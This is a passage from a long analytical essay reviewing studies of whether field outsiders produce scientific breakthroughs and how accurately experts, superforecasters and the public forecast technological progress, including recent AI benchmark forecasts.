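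Jeppesen and Lakhani studied a modern version in which they could count the failures. InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, posts research problems online for other firms, which pay a cash prize for a solution. The firms judge entries without knowing who sent them. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000. Of up to 80,000 registered scientists, 14,659 downloaded at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won, or about 6 per cent of those who submitted a solution and 0.4 per cent of those who downloaded a problem.

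The researchers then asked the 993 how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. After adjusting for who had chosen to enter, they found that each step further from the problem's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent.

It is not clear how large that effect is. If 3.3 per cent is a change in the odds, moving from one end of the scale to the other raises them by only about a fifth (1.033⁶ ≈ 1.21). But the type of statistical model that Jeppesen and Lakhani used normally yields changes in probability. If they meant percentage points, the same move would add about 20 points to the chance of winning, in a sample where 12 per cent won. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, though they attributed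 this to the smaller sample. The winners also rated their distance from the problem after winning, which may have influenced their answers.

A typical winner was closer to a specialist from another field than to an amateur or a generalist. About two-thirds of the people who answered had doctorates, and people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. In one contest that Jeppesen and Lakhani cite, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem using principles of electromagnetism.

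They explain such wins by how a person represents a problem. In polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance and direction from a centre, a circle of radius 5 is r = 5, while in ordinary coordinates it is x² + y² = 25. A straight line can be as simple as x = 5 in ordinary coordinates but becomes r = 5/cos θ in polar ones. Someone who knows only one system will find certain shapes hard, and a newcomer who knows the other may find them easy. Most newcomers' representations will not help, though, so it takes many newcomers to find one who does.

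The InnoCentive contests also favoured outsiders because most of the firms had already tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories. Suppose a firm's chemists solve 80 of its 100 problems, and the firm posts the other 20, which need a method from elsewhere. Outsiders will then beat chemists on the website, even though chemists solved most of the firm's problems. The evidence therefore applies best to problems on which the usual method has already failed.

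### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

The researchers took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life. They used a search program at the US National Library of Medicine to find papers on similar topics, and treated each group of similar papers as a small field. This gave them 3,076 fields, with about 76 papers each when the scientist died. They compared these with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

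After a scientist's death, former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison group, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. The gap widened over time, and after five years the non-collaborators had made up the whole loss. Their increase was largest among the papers that were later cited most.

| Later citations of the paper | Change in papers by people who had not worked with the scientist |
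|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. To illustrate the last row, suppose such people would have written 1,000 papers in these fields without the deaths, ten of them in the top 1 per cent. After the deaths they write 1,086, about 14 of them in the top 1 per cent. If the deaths did not affect the original 1,000, nearly four of the 86 extra papers are this highly cited, more than four times the usual rate.

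The newcomers worked on the field's main questions but drew on sources from elsewhere. The number of papers citing earlier work in the field did not increase, while the number citing none of it rose by about 14 per cent. According to the summary of an earlier version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the extra papers came disproportionately from people who had not been active in the field. These people were still biomedical researchers, perhaps often from a neighbouring speciality, so they were outsiders only in a narrow sense.

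Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. They think the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to put newcomers off. After the scientist's death, close colleagues in some fields also seem to have kept newcomers out, especially where their positions gave them influence over funding or publication.

This changes how to read the outsiders' share of breakthroughs. A leading scientist may see no promising rival approach in the field because his or her presence has led the people who might have tried one to go elsewhere. The study does not support the stronger claim that eminent scientists reject new truths until they die. Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier research gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

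### Surprising combinations

A much larger study measured how far each paper departed from what its field would expect. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They built a model that predicts which keywords will appear together in next year's papers. It estimates how common a combination will be as

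λ = (Σ_d Π θ_id) × Π r_i

where θ_id is the probability that keyword i belongs to topic d, r_i is the keyword's popularity, the products run over the keywords in the combination and the sum runs over the topics.

Suppose there are two topics. The keyword "enzyme" belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, "inhibitor" with 0.8 and 0.2, and "laser" with 0.1 and 0.9. Enzyme and inhibitor score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Enzyme and laser score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three words are equally popular, the model predicts about four times as many papers on enzymes and inhibitors as on enzymes and lasers, so a paper on enzymes and lasers is more surprising. Shi and Evans applied the same method to the journals that each paper cited.

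Nearly half of the biomedical papers that were most surprising on both measures were among the 10 per cent most cited of their year. Shi and Evans then compared three sources of surprising work: scientists who have published in an unusual mixture of fields, teams whose members come from an unusual mixture of fields, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish in a journal far from their usual ones. All three were associated with more citations, expeditions most strongly. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited. For patents, distance made no significant difference.

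Shi and Evans could count only papers that journals had accepted, so their data can't show how often outsiders' attempts succeed. Suppose insiders submit 1,000 papers to a journal, which accepts 500, and 50 of those become highly cited. Outsiders also submit 1,000, but the journal accepts only 40, of which 14 become highly cited. Among published papers, 35 per cent of the outsiders' become highly cited, compared with 10 per cent of the insiders', a ratio of 3.5. Among submitted papers, though, only 1.4 per cent of the outsiders' become highly cited, compared with 5 per cent of the insiders'. Shi and Evans suggest that the link between surprise and citations depends on the scepticism that unusual work has to survive in peer review.

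### The pivot penalty

The strongest evidence against outsiders comes from a study of researchers who change direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed about 26 million papers and 1.8 million American patents. For each paper, they compared the journals that it cited with the journals that its author had cited in the previous three years. They defined the size of the pivot as

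1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are lists of how often the author cited each journal before and in the new paper. If a scientist has cited journal A 60 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites only A, the pivot is 0.17. If the new paper splits its references equally between A and an unfamiliar journal C, it is 0.41. If it cites only C, it is 1.

Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were in the top 5 per cent for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The figures for patents were 8.0 and 3.8 per cent. The penalty for pivoting has grown over five decades, and it appeared in every major branch of science, at every career stage and in different kinds of collaboration. Manuscripts with large pivots were also less likely to be published in a journal. Many scientists had good reasons to turn to COVID-19 during the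 pandemic, but those who moved furthest from their earlier work again did worse.

According to The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought an earlier version of the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also raised the timing of rewards and the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Timing could matter a good deal. If a scientist's first paper in a new field is poor and her fifth is excellent, a study of individual papers will record a penalty for the first and treat the fifth as an insider's work.

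Peer review can't fully explain why pivots do so badly when expeditions do so well, because both studies mostly covered published papers. A likelier reason is that they measured different kinds of movement. A statistician who applies a statistical method to a question about cancer and publishes in a cancer journal, but still cites mostly statistics, has made a long expedition and only a small pivot. If she drops statistics and starts to work like a cancer biologist, she has made a large pivot, and she is competing with people who have done such work for years. If this explanation is right, scientists do well when they take a method they know to a distant audience and badly when they leave their own knowledge behind.

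Nobody has tested that reading directly, and the two studies also used different comparison groups. Shi and Evans compared each paper with all the others in the same database that year, while Hill and colleagues compared each paper only with others in its own field. A scientist who moves from a little-cited speciality to a heavily cited one could therefore score higher on Shi and Evans's measure without doing better than her new colleagues.

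A smaller study, *Become a better you* (2021), compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and found that those who changed direction more saw a larger rise in average citations per paper. The pattern remained after accounting for moves to more fashionable fields. But scientists whose early work attracts little attention have more reason to change direction and more room to improve. The comparison also leaves out people who changed direction and then stopped publishing.

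According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who applied for doctorates outside their original discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations later. If prejudice alone explained their lower admission rate, one would expect those admitted to do better than average. Admissions committees may therefore have judged most of these applicants correctly, though students can fail to graduate for reasons other than a lack of talent, such as having to learn the basics of a subject quickly.

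### How experts judge unfamiliar ideas

Experts decide which outsiders get funding and journal space, so their judgment affects how many attempts outsiders can make. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on this judgment at a leading American medical school, where proposals were randomly assigned to researchers who did not know who had written them. The experiment measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

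The experiment did not track what the projects achieved, so the low scores for novelty may have been fair. If large departures usually fail, as the pivot study suggests, a reviewer who marks them down will usually be right, but will also turn down most of the few that would have succeeded.

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) compared the decisions of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health with later results. Committee members sometimes assess applicants whose work they have cited, which might make them biased, better informed or both. To separate the effects, Li used the fact that permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, and she measured the quality of an application by the research that later grew out of it. Members favoured applications in their own area, whatever their quality, but they were also better at telling the good ones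 from the bad. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a committee that excluded everyone close to a topic might choose worse projects.

Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own, while the medical school's reviewers marked such work down, possibly because the settings differed. The medical researchers scored anonymous proposals alone, whereas members of a grant committee know who the applicants are, argue in a meeting, and have an interest in getting their own area funded. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in both settings, because an idea from another field loses marks at the medical school if it is very novel and may have nobody to argue for it on a grant committee.

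The disadvantage may not be large everywhere. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a 2025 study of how journals and their reviewers rate work that crosses disciplines, found only modest differences in ratings. Whether the difference was positive or negative depended on whether a paper mixed topics or drew on sources from several fields. Journals that described themselves as interdisciplinary rated both kinds of paper more highly, which suggests that editors can change how reviewers treat such work.

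### Do mixed teams explain the record better?

AlphaGo's lead authors and several of AlphaFold's were specialists who used methods from machine learning. Such cases suggest that breakthroughs come more from teams that combine knowledge of the field with a method from outside it than from pure outsiders.

The best statistical support for this comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which examined 17.9 million papers. It scored each pair of journals a paper cited by how often other papers cited the two together. Papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones did best, and were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. Teams were about 38 per cent more likely than single authors to add unusual pairs to conventional ones. Similarly, newcomers to the fields that lost a leading scientist brought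 outside sources to those fields' central questions.

But none of this shows that the team has to be mixed. One person can learn both the method and the field, as the Wrights did. Shi and Evans came closest to testing mixed teams directly. They found that an unusual mix of backgrounds within a team predicted success less well than a long expedition did, and that expeditions also did well when the team and its members' careers were ordinary. Hill and colleagues found that collaboration did not remove the pivot penalty. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that entrants who had worked in teams were no more likely to win, though only about a tenth had done so and the study did not record their backgrounds.

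Knowledge of the field may matter partly because it helps outsiders gain acceptance. In the study of doctoral applicants, having a referee who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission, though the evidence was only suggestive. A specialist on a mixed team may help newcomers in a similar way, by telling them which problems matter and persuading other specialists to take the results seriously.

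The data support applying a method from another field to a problem that insiders have already defined more clearly than they support using mixed teams. There is little evidence that an outsider's attempt is usually more likely to succeed than an insider's. The exception is problems that insiders have already failed to solve, and even there the evidence comes mainly from 39 winners who answered a survey.

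A direct comparison would need a list of everyone who tried to reach the same goal, including those who failed, and the fields they trained in. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, has published the names of its entrants since 1994, so someone could classify them as insiders, outsiders or mixed teams. But there have been so few large advances in that time that the result would probably depend on how DeepMind was classified.

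## How often are experts wrong about what is near?

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to human survival, the philosopher Toby Ord warned against relying on eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or remote, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". He cited Rutherford's "moonshine", Fermi's "remote possibility" and Wilbur Wright's prediction that men would not fly for fifty years. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay had used the same three cases, along with the surprise of the atomic bomb. Aird agreed with their conclusion but thought these cases support it less well than both writers implied.

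### Four famous misses

Rutherford's dismissal itself prompted Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, so Aird found it less remarkable that the idea came so soon afterwards. If Rutherford was hiding his fears, as Jenkin has argued, the case shows only that experts may mislead the public about dangerous subjects.

Fermi's phrase makes his forecast sound worse than it was, since he meant ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist who was present, objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Aird wrote that we would need a fair sample of Fermi's other predictions to know whether he was a good forecaster.

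The only evidence that Wilbur Wright said people would not fly for fifty years is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, seven years after the supposed remark. He may have remembered it correctly, but Aird suggested that he might have made it up to impress his audience, that the story might have grown in his memory, or that he might have spoken in frustration rather than made a forecast. Even if he did say it, he said it privately to his brother, so it is a poor guide to what experts say in public.

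Aird pointed out that more people expected the atomic bomb than Yudkowsky's account suggests, because Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had programmes of their own. He knew of no clear evidence about what scientists outside those programmes would have predicted. Hahn's surprise at Farm Hall isn't such evidence, since he knew the German programme well.

### What a search for misses can prove

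Aird's more general objection is to how the cases were found. Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all wanted to make the same point and drew on the same few stories, probably because they had read one another or a common source. People who look for mistakes will find some even if mistakes are rare. Aird wrote in a footnote that his colleagues' four cases were almost as likely to turn up if experts are right 99 per cent of the time as if they are right 1 per cent of the time.

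The same is true of a less extreme comparison. Suppose a searcher can look through 1,000 recorded statements that some technology is impossible or remote. If experts are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the searcher should expect about ten misses and has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least four. If they are wrong half the time, the searcher is practically certain to find four. The table compares this with a smaller search and a random draw.

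| What someone observes | Chance if experts are wrong 1% of the time | Chance if they are wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least four misses among 1,000 statements | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| At least four misses among 200 statements | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| Four statements drawn at random, all misses | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16 |

A reader who starts by thinking the two error rates equally likely should barely change their view after the search of 1,000 statements. After the search of 200, they should put the chance of the higher rate at about 88 per cent, and after the random draw they could be almost sure of it. We can therefore infer little about how often experts are wrong from the famous misses unless we know how many statements the searchers could have chosen from, and nobody has counted those statements.

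### Replies to Aird

Several readers disputed the details. One thought the Rutherford story supported Ord's argument, because nobody could have foreseen that a dismissive speech would set off the discovery. If such speeches often provoke people to prove them wrong, expert dismissals are even less reliable than Ord claimed. Aird accepted part of this but expected such provocations to matter less than ordinary mistakes.

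Another reader said a badly expressed forecast can do as much harm as a wrong one. If an expert says "remote" and means ten per cent, the public assumes a much smaller chance and acts on that. Aird replied that the two problems need different remedies. Asking for a number, as someone did with Fermi, fixes the wording, but if the estimate itself is wrong, a number may only make the mistake look more precise.

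A third reader fairly complained that a defender can excuse almost any failed prediction. Someone who examines the failures closely should examine the successes just as closely, because an expert who correctly called a technology remote may also have spoken loosely or guessed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, made the most useful objection, which was that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small group. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. Kokotajlo thought both might belong in the top 20, in which case the minimum for that group would be 10 per cent. He also suggested a fairer sample, a list by the research group AI Impacts of technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends.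 The group had not chosen them for having surprised experts.

Aird called this a good point and agreed that the most important technologies were what Ord and Yudkowsky cared about. But Kokotajlo's figure is the share of breakthroughs that took people by surprise, while Aird's is the share of dismissive statements that turned out to be wrong.

Experts can be wrong in only a small share of their dismissals and still miss most breakthroughs. Suppose there are 1,000 technical goals, of which people reach 20 within five years, and experts call 985 of them remote, including 15 of the 20. Only 1.5 per cent of their dismissals were wrong (15 out of 985), yet they missed 75 per cent of the breakthroughs (15 out of 20). An investor should mostly trust these experts when they reject a proposal, but a government that wants warning of the next atomic bomb should not rely on them. Ord was writing about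 dangers of that kind.

### Dates for a vaccine

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by asking experts for forecasts and then grading every answer. In early summer 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked 28 vaccine specialists, with a median of 25 years' experience, when three vaccine milestones would be reached in the United States or Canada. Each specialist gave a best guess and the earliest and latest dates they expected. The table compares the typical answers, as reported in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with the outcomes.

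| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| A vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| A vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 in the United States |

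The first outcome is Pfizer's announcement that its vaccine was 90 per cent effective, which *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* lists among the main events of that year.

All three milestones came before even the typical soonest date the specialists gave. Counting from the start of July 2020, the specialists expected to wait about 8, 9 and 15 months, but the actual waits were about 4, 5 and 10, so they overestimated the time by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

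The specialists expected a vaccine within 15 months, so they did not think it remote, and their error does not count as missing an imminent breakthrough. Their forecasts were already much shorter than the roughly four years taken by the mumps vaccine, the fastest before then. The three errors are also close to a single error, because the same vaccine reached all the milestones. If Pfizer's trial had failed and the others had run late, the same forecasts might have looked too optimistic.

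The specialists also gave a 30 per cent chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive a boxed warning, the American regulator's strongest safety label, and a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. Neither happened, which is reasonably consistent with those estimates.

In October 2020, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* combined expert interviews with a mathematical model and gave a 50 per cent chance of a vaccine by the end of April 2021. Britain approved Pfizer's vaccine well before then, in early December. Ordinary doctors were more pessimistic. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23.2 per cent thought there would never be a useful vaccine, even though one was only months away. However, few of these doctors can have worked on vaccines.

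Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, also asked 1,015 American and 1,049 Canadian laypeople the same questions. The laypeople's median dates were within three months of the experts'. The experts were more accurate on the first two milestones, by one to two and a half months, and the laypeople were slightly more accurate on the third.

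Specialists did much better on the setbacks, to which the public gave chances of 59 and 55 per cent. The Brier score, a common way to grade such estimates, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The specialists averaged (0.30² + 0.40²)/2, or about 0.13, and the public about 0.33. Answering "50 per cent" to both questions would have scored 0.25.

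Members of the public also disagreed among themselves far more than the specialists did. About 38 per cent dated the public vaccine before June 2021, which was the right direction, but some of them believed that a vaccine was already available.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in the relevant subjects or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

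Both groups expected too little from AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results of three tests of language models, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
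| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four results together. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

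On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

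The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have expected faster progress because people who work on a technology know the plans for it better than the obstacles. These experts are not an example of specialists failing to see what is coming.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen.

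Scores of this kind are a poor measure of how well someone foresees breakthroughs. Take 100 goals, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, of which people reach three. A forecaster who gives every goal a zero chance misses all three breakthroughs and has an average Brier score of 0.03. A forecaster who gives every goal its true chance scores 0.0291, which is barely better. A person can therefore score very well over many questions and still give no useful warning of breakthroughs.

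### Coding tests and mathematics

Since 2025 the institute has also run a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who answer new questions each month. The first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

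In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score an AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost immediately. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

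The test has only 15 problems, though, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post, so 33 per cent means five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI models as a group could do. Chance cannot easily explain the whole gap, because a model with a 14 per cent chance on each problem would solve five or more of the 15 only about one time in twenty. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best score later rose to 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

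Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, graded his own and other people's forecasts in an essay published on 24 October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. AI actually scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

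Mathematicians had expected the test to last longer too. When the research group Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath test in November 2024, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought its hardest problems would resist AI for "several years at least". They did so for less than two. Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 and the latest scores probably do not refer to exactly the same questions.

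Todd gives two reasons for his own mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, because in both cases the odds of solving a problem roughly double. Someone who sees only a gain of two points will expect the next gain to be two points as well.

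The largest gap between forecast and outcome is in unsolved mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. By Todd's account, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, which could take years. If it is right, the median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was wrong by about 28 years. The median expert on the forecasting panel did better, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

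This is the clearest case in the scored data of experts missing an imminent breakthrough, but the survey's dates are rough. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same survey, gives 2042 as the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098, which is 56 years later, although the two questions are nearly the same. It is also odd to expect machines to outdo people at everything twelve years before they can solve a famous mathematics problem. Many respondents probably gave a quick impression, and none worked from a detailed plan.

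Only about 10 per cent of the researchers who received the survey answered it. Its organisers also think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those conferences, so it missed many of the people who know the most.

In 2016 the researchers' median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2061, and in 2022 it was still 2059. It moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 a year later. Forecasters who repeatedly revise a date in the same direction have probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence. But one surprising event could explain most of this change, because 12 of the 19 years came between 2022 and 2023.

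### Forecasts that came too early

Some experts have made the opposite mistake and predicted a breakthrough too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, because neural networks would do the job better within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after 2021. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

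Hinton knew the new method as well as anyone, but he was an outsider to radiology and misjudged the job, which also includes talking to patients and other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. Newcomb and the gas-turbine committee knew what the task required but misjudged the means. An expert in the method may be as bad at predicting when a breakthrough will come as an expert in the field, though the two will tend to be wrong in different directions.

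AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks four of five settled forecasts as wrong, including Hinton's. The other three misses were predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The forecast marked correct was the Olympiad gold medal. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be bold, so it will turn up people who were too confident, just as Clarke's search for dismissals turned up experts who were too cautious.

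Dario Amodei's prediction about code was close to right for his own company, Anthropic. He said in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. This fits a rule Todd derived from such cases, that what the heads of AI companies predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

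Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also graded *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario describing month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They later raised this to about 75 per cent, at which twelve months of predicted progress takes sixteen. Most of the panel made larger errors, even though many readers found the scenario extreme.

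The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts are much less accurate than these grades suggest. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, criticises projections from the research group METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Test tasks need answers that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Progress on METR's tests, though, was fast. Todd reports that most of the forecasting panel expected AI to manage three-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI's progress on tests in the same year that they overestimate its progress on real work.

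Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026) that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but that the growth and job losses many of them also expected have not arrived. Todd agrees about the economy so far, and says that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, so the cautious majority has been right on that question.

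Forecast dates can also move later, as the median date for "weakly general AI" did between 2025 and 2026 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions. In July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The change is hard to interpret because the question has unusual conditions. A single system must pass a strict conversation test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn to explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. These conditions date from 2020, and developers may have little reason to build one system that meets them all. Some forecasters may have chosen a later date because they expected nobody to run the tests, even if they thought AI was improving quickly.

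### Did experts do worse than other people?

| Forecasts | Experts compared with | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine dates, 2020 | General public | Experts on two milestones, the public on one |
| Vaccine setbacks, 2020 | General public | Experts |
| 38 tournament questions, 2022 | Educated public | Experts, by a wide margin |
| 38 tournament questions, 2022 | Superforecasters | About equal |
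| Four AI results, 2022 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| Climate technology, 2022 | Superforecasters | Superforecasters |
| 38 tournament questions, 2022 | Extending the current trend | Individual experts did no better |

Experts did no worse than other people in these comparisons, with climate technology the main exception. When experts underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters and the public underestimated it more, and Todd ranks the three groups the same way for the past 18 months. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting political events over a year or so, where things usually stay as they are, and a habit of expecting little change may have made their AI forecasts worse.

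Averaging also makes the groups more accurate, because people's separate errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, so it could not prevent either group from underestimating AI.

Only the heads of AI companies erred consistently in the other direction, and according to Todd their error was small. They know more than other forecasters because they see unreleased models, but they also raise money by promising rapid progress, and both would make them more optimistic than the panel. One good record over 18 months isn't enough to tell how much each contributed, and their forecasts might be much less accurate in a period of slower progress.

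Extending the trend did at least as well as individual experts in the tournament. For AI since 2024, it would have beaten most experts if the forecaster used the faster recent trend. But in 2014, it would have predicted no progress in computer Go or on the hardest protein targets.

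## What signs were available before the breakthroughs?

Extending a flat trend gives no warning of a breakthrough, so a forecaster has to look for other signs that somebody is close to one. In 1942 a Soviet physicist found such a sign when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

### The missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that a uranium nucleus sometimes splits by itself, and they reported this in the American journal *Physical Review*. After the German invasion, Flyorov trained as an air force engineer. Early in 1942, according to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and the leading Americans had stopped publishing on fission. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий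 Флёров* reports that he concluded Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret.

A gap in publication is more informative in a busy field than in a quiet one. Physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission in 1939, or about eight a month. If papers appeared at random at that rate, only about one month in 4,000 would have none. In a field that produces one paper every two months, most months have none.

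Still, the silence could have had other causes. The war had moved many American and British physicists to radar, so a physicist who stopped publishing was not necessarily building a bomb. It was also impossible to tell from the silence how far the work had got. When Flyorov noticed it, Fermi had not yet built a pile that promised a chain reaction, and the first bomb test was three years away. German physicists could probably see the same silence, but it does not seem to have worried them.

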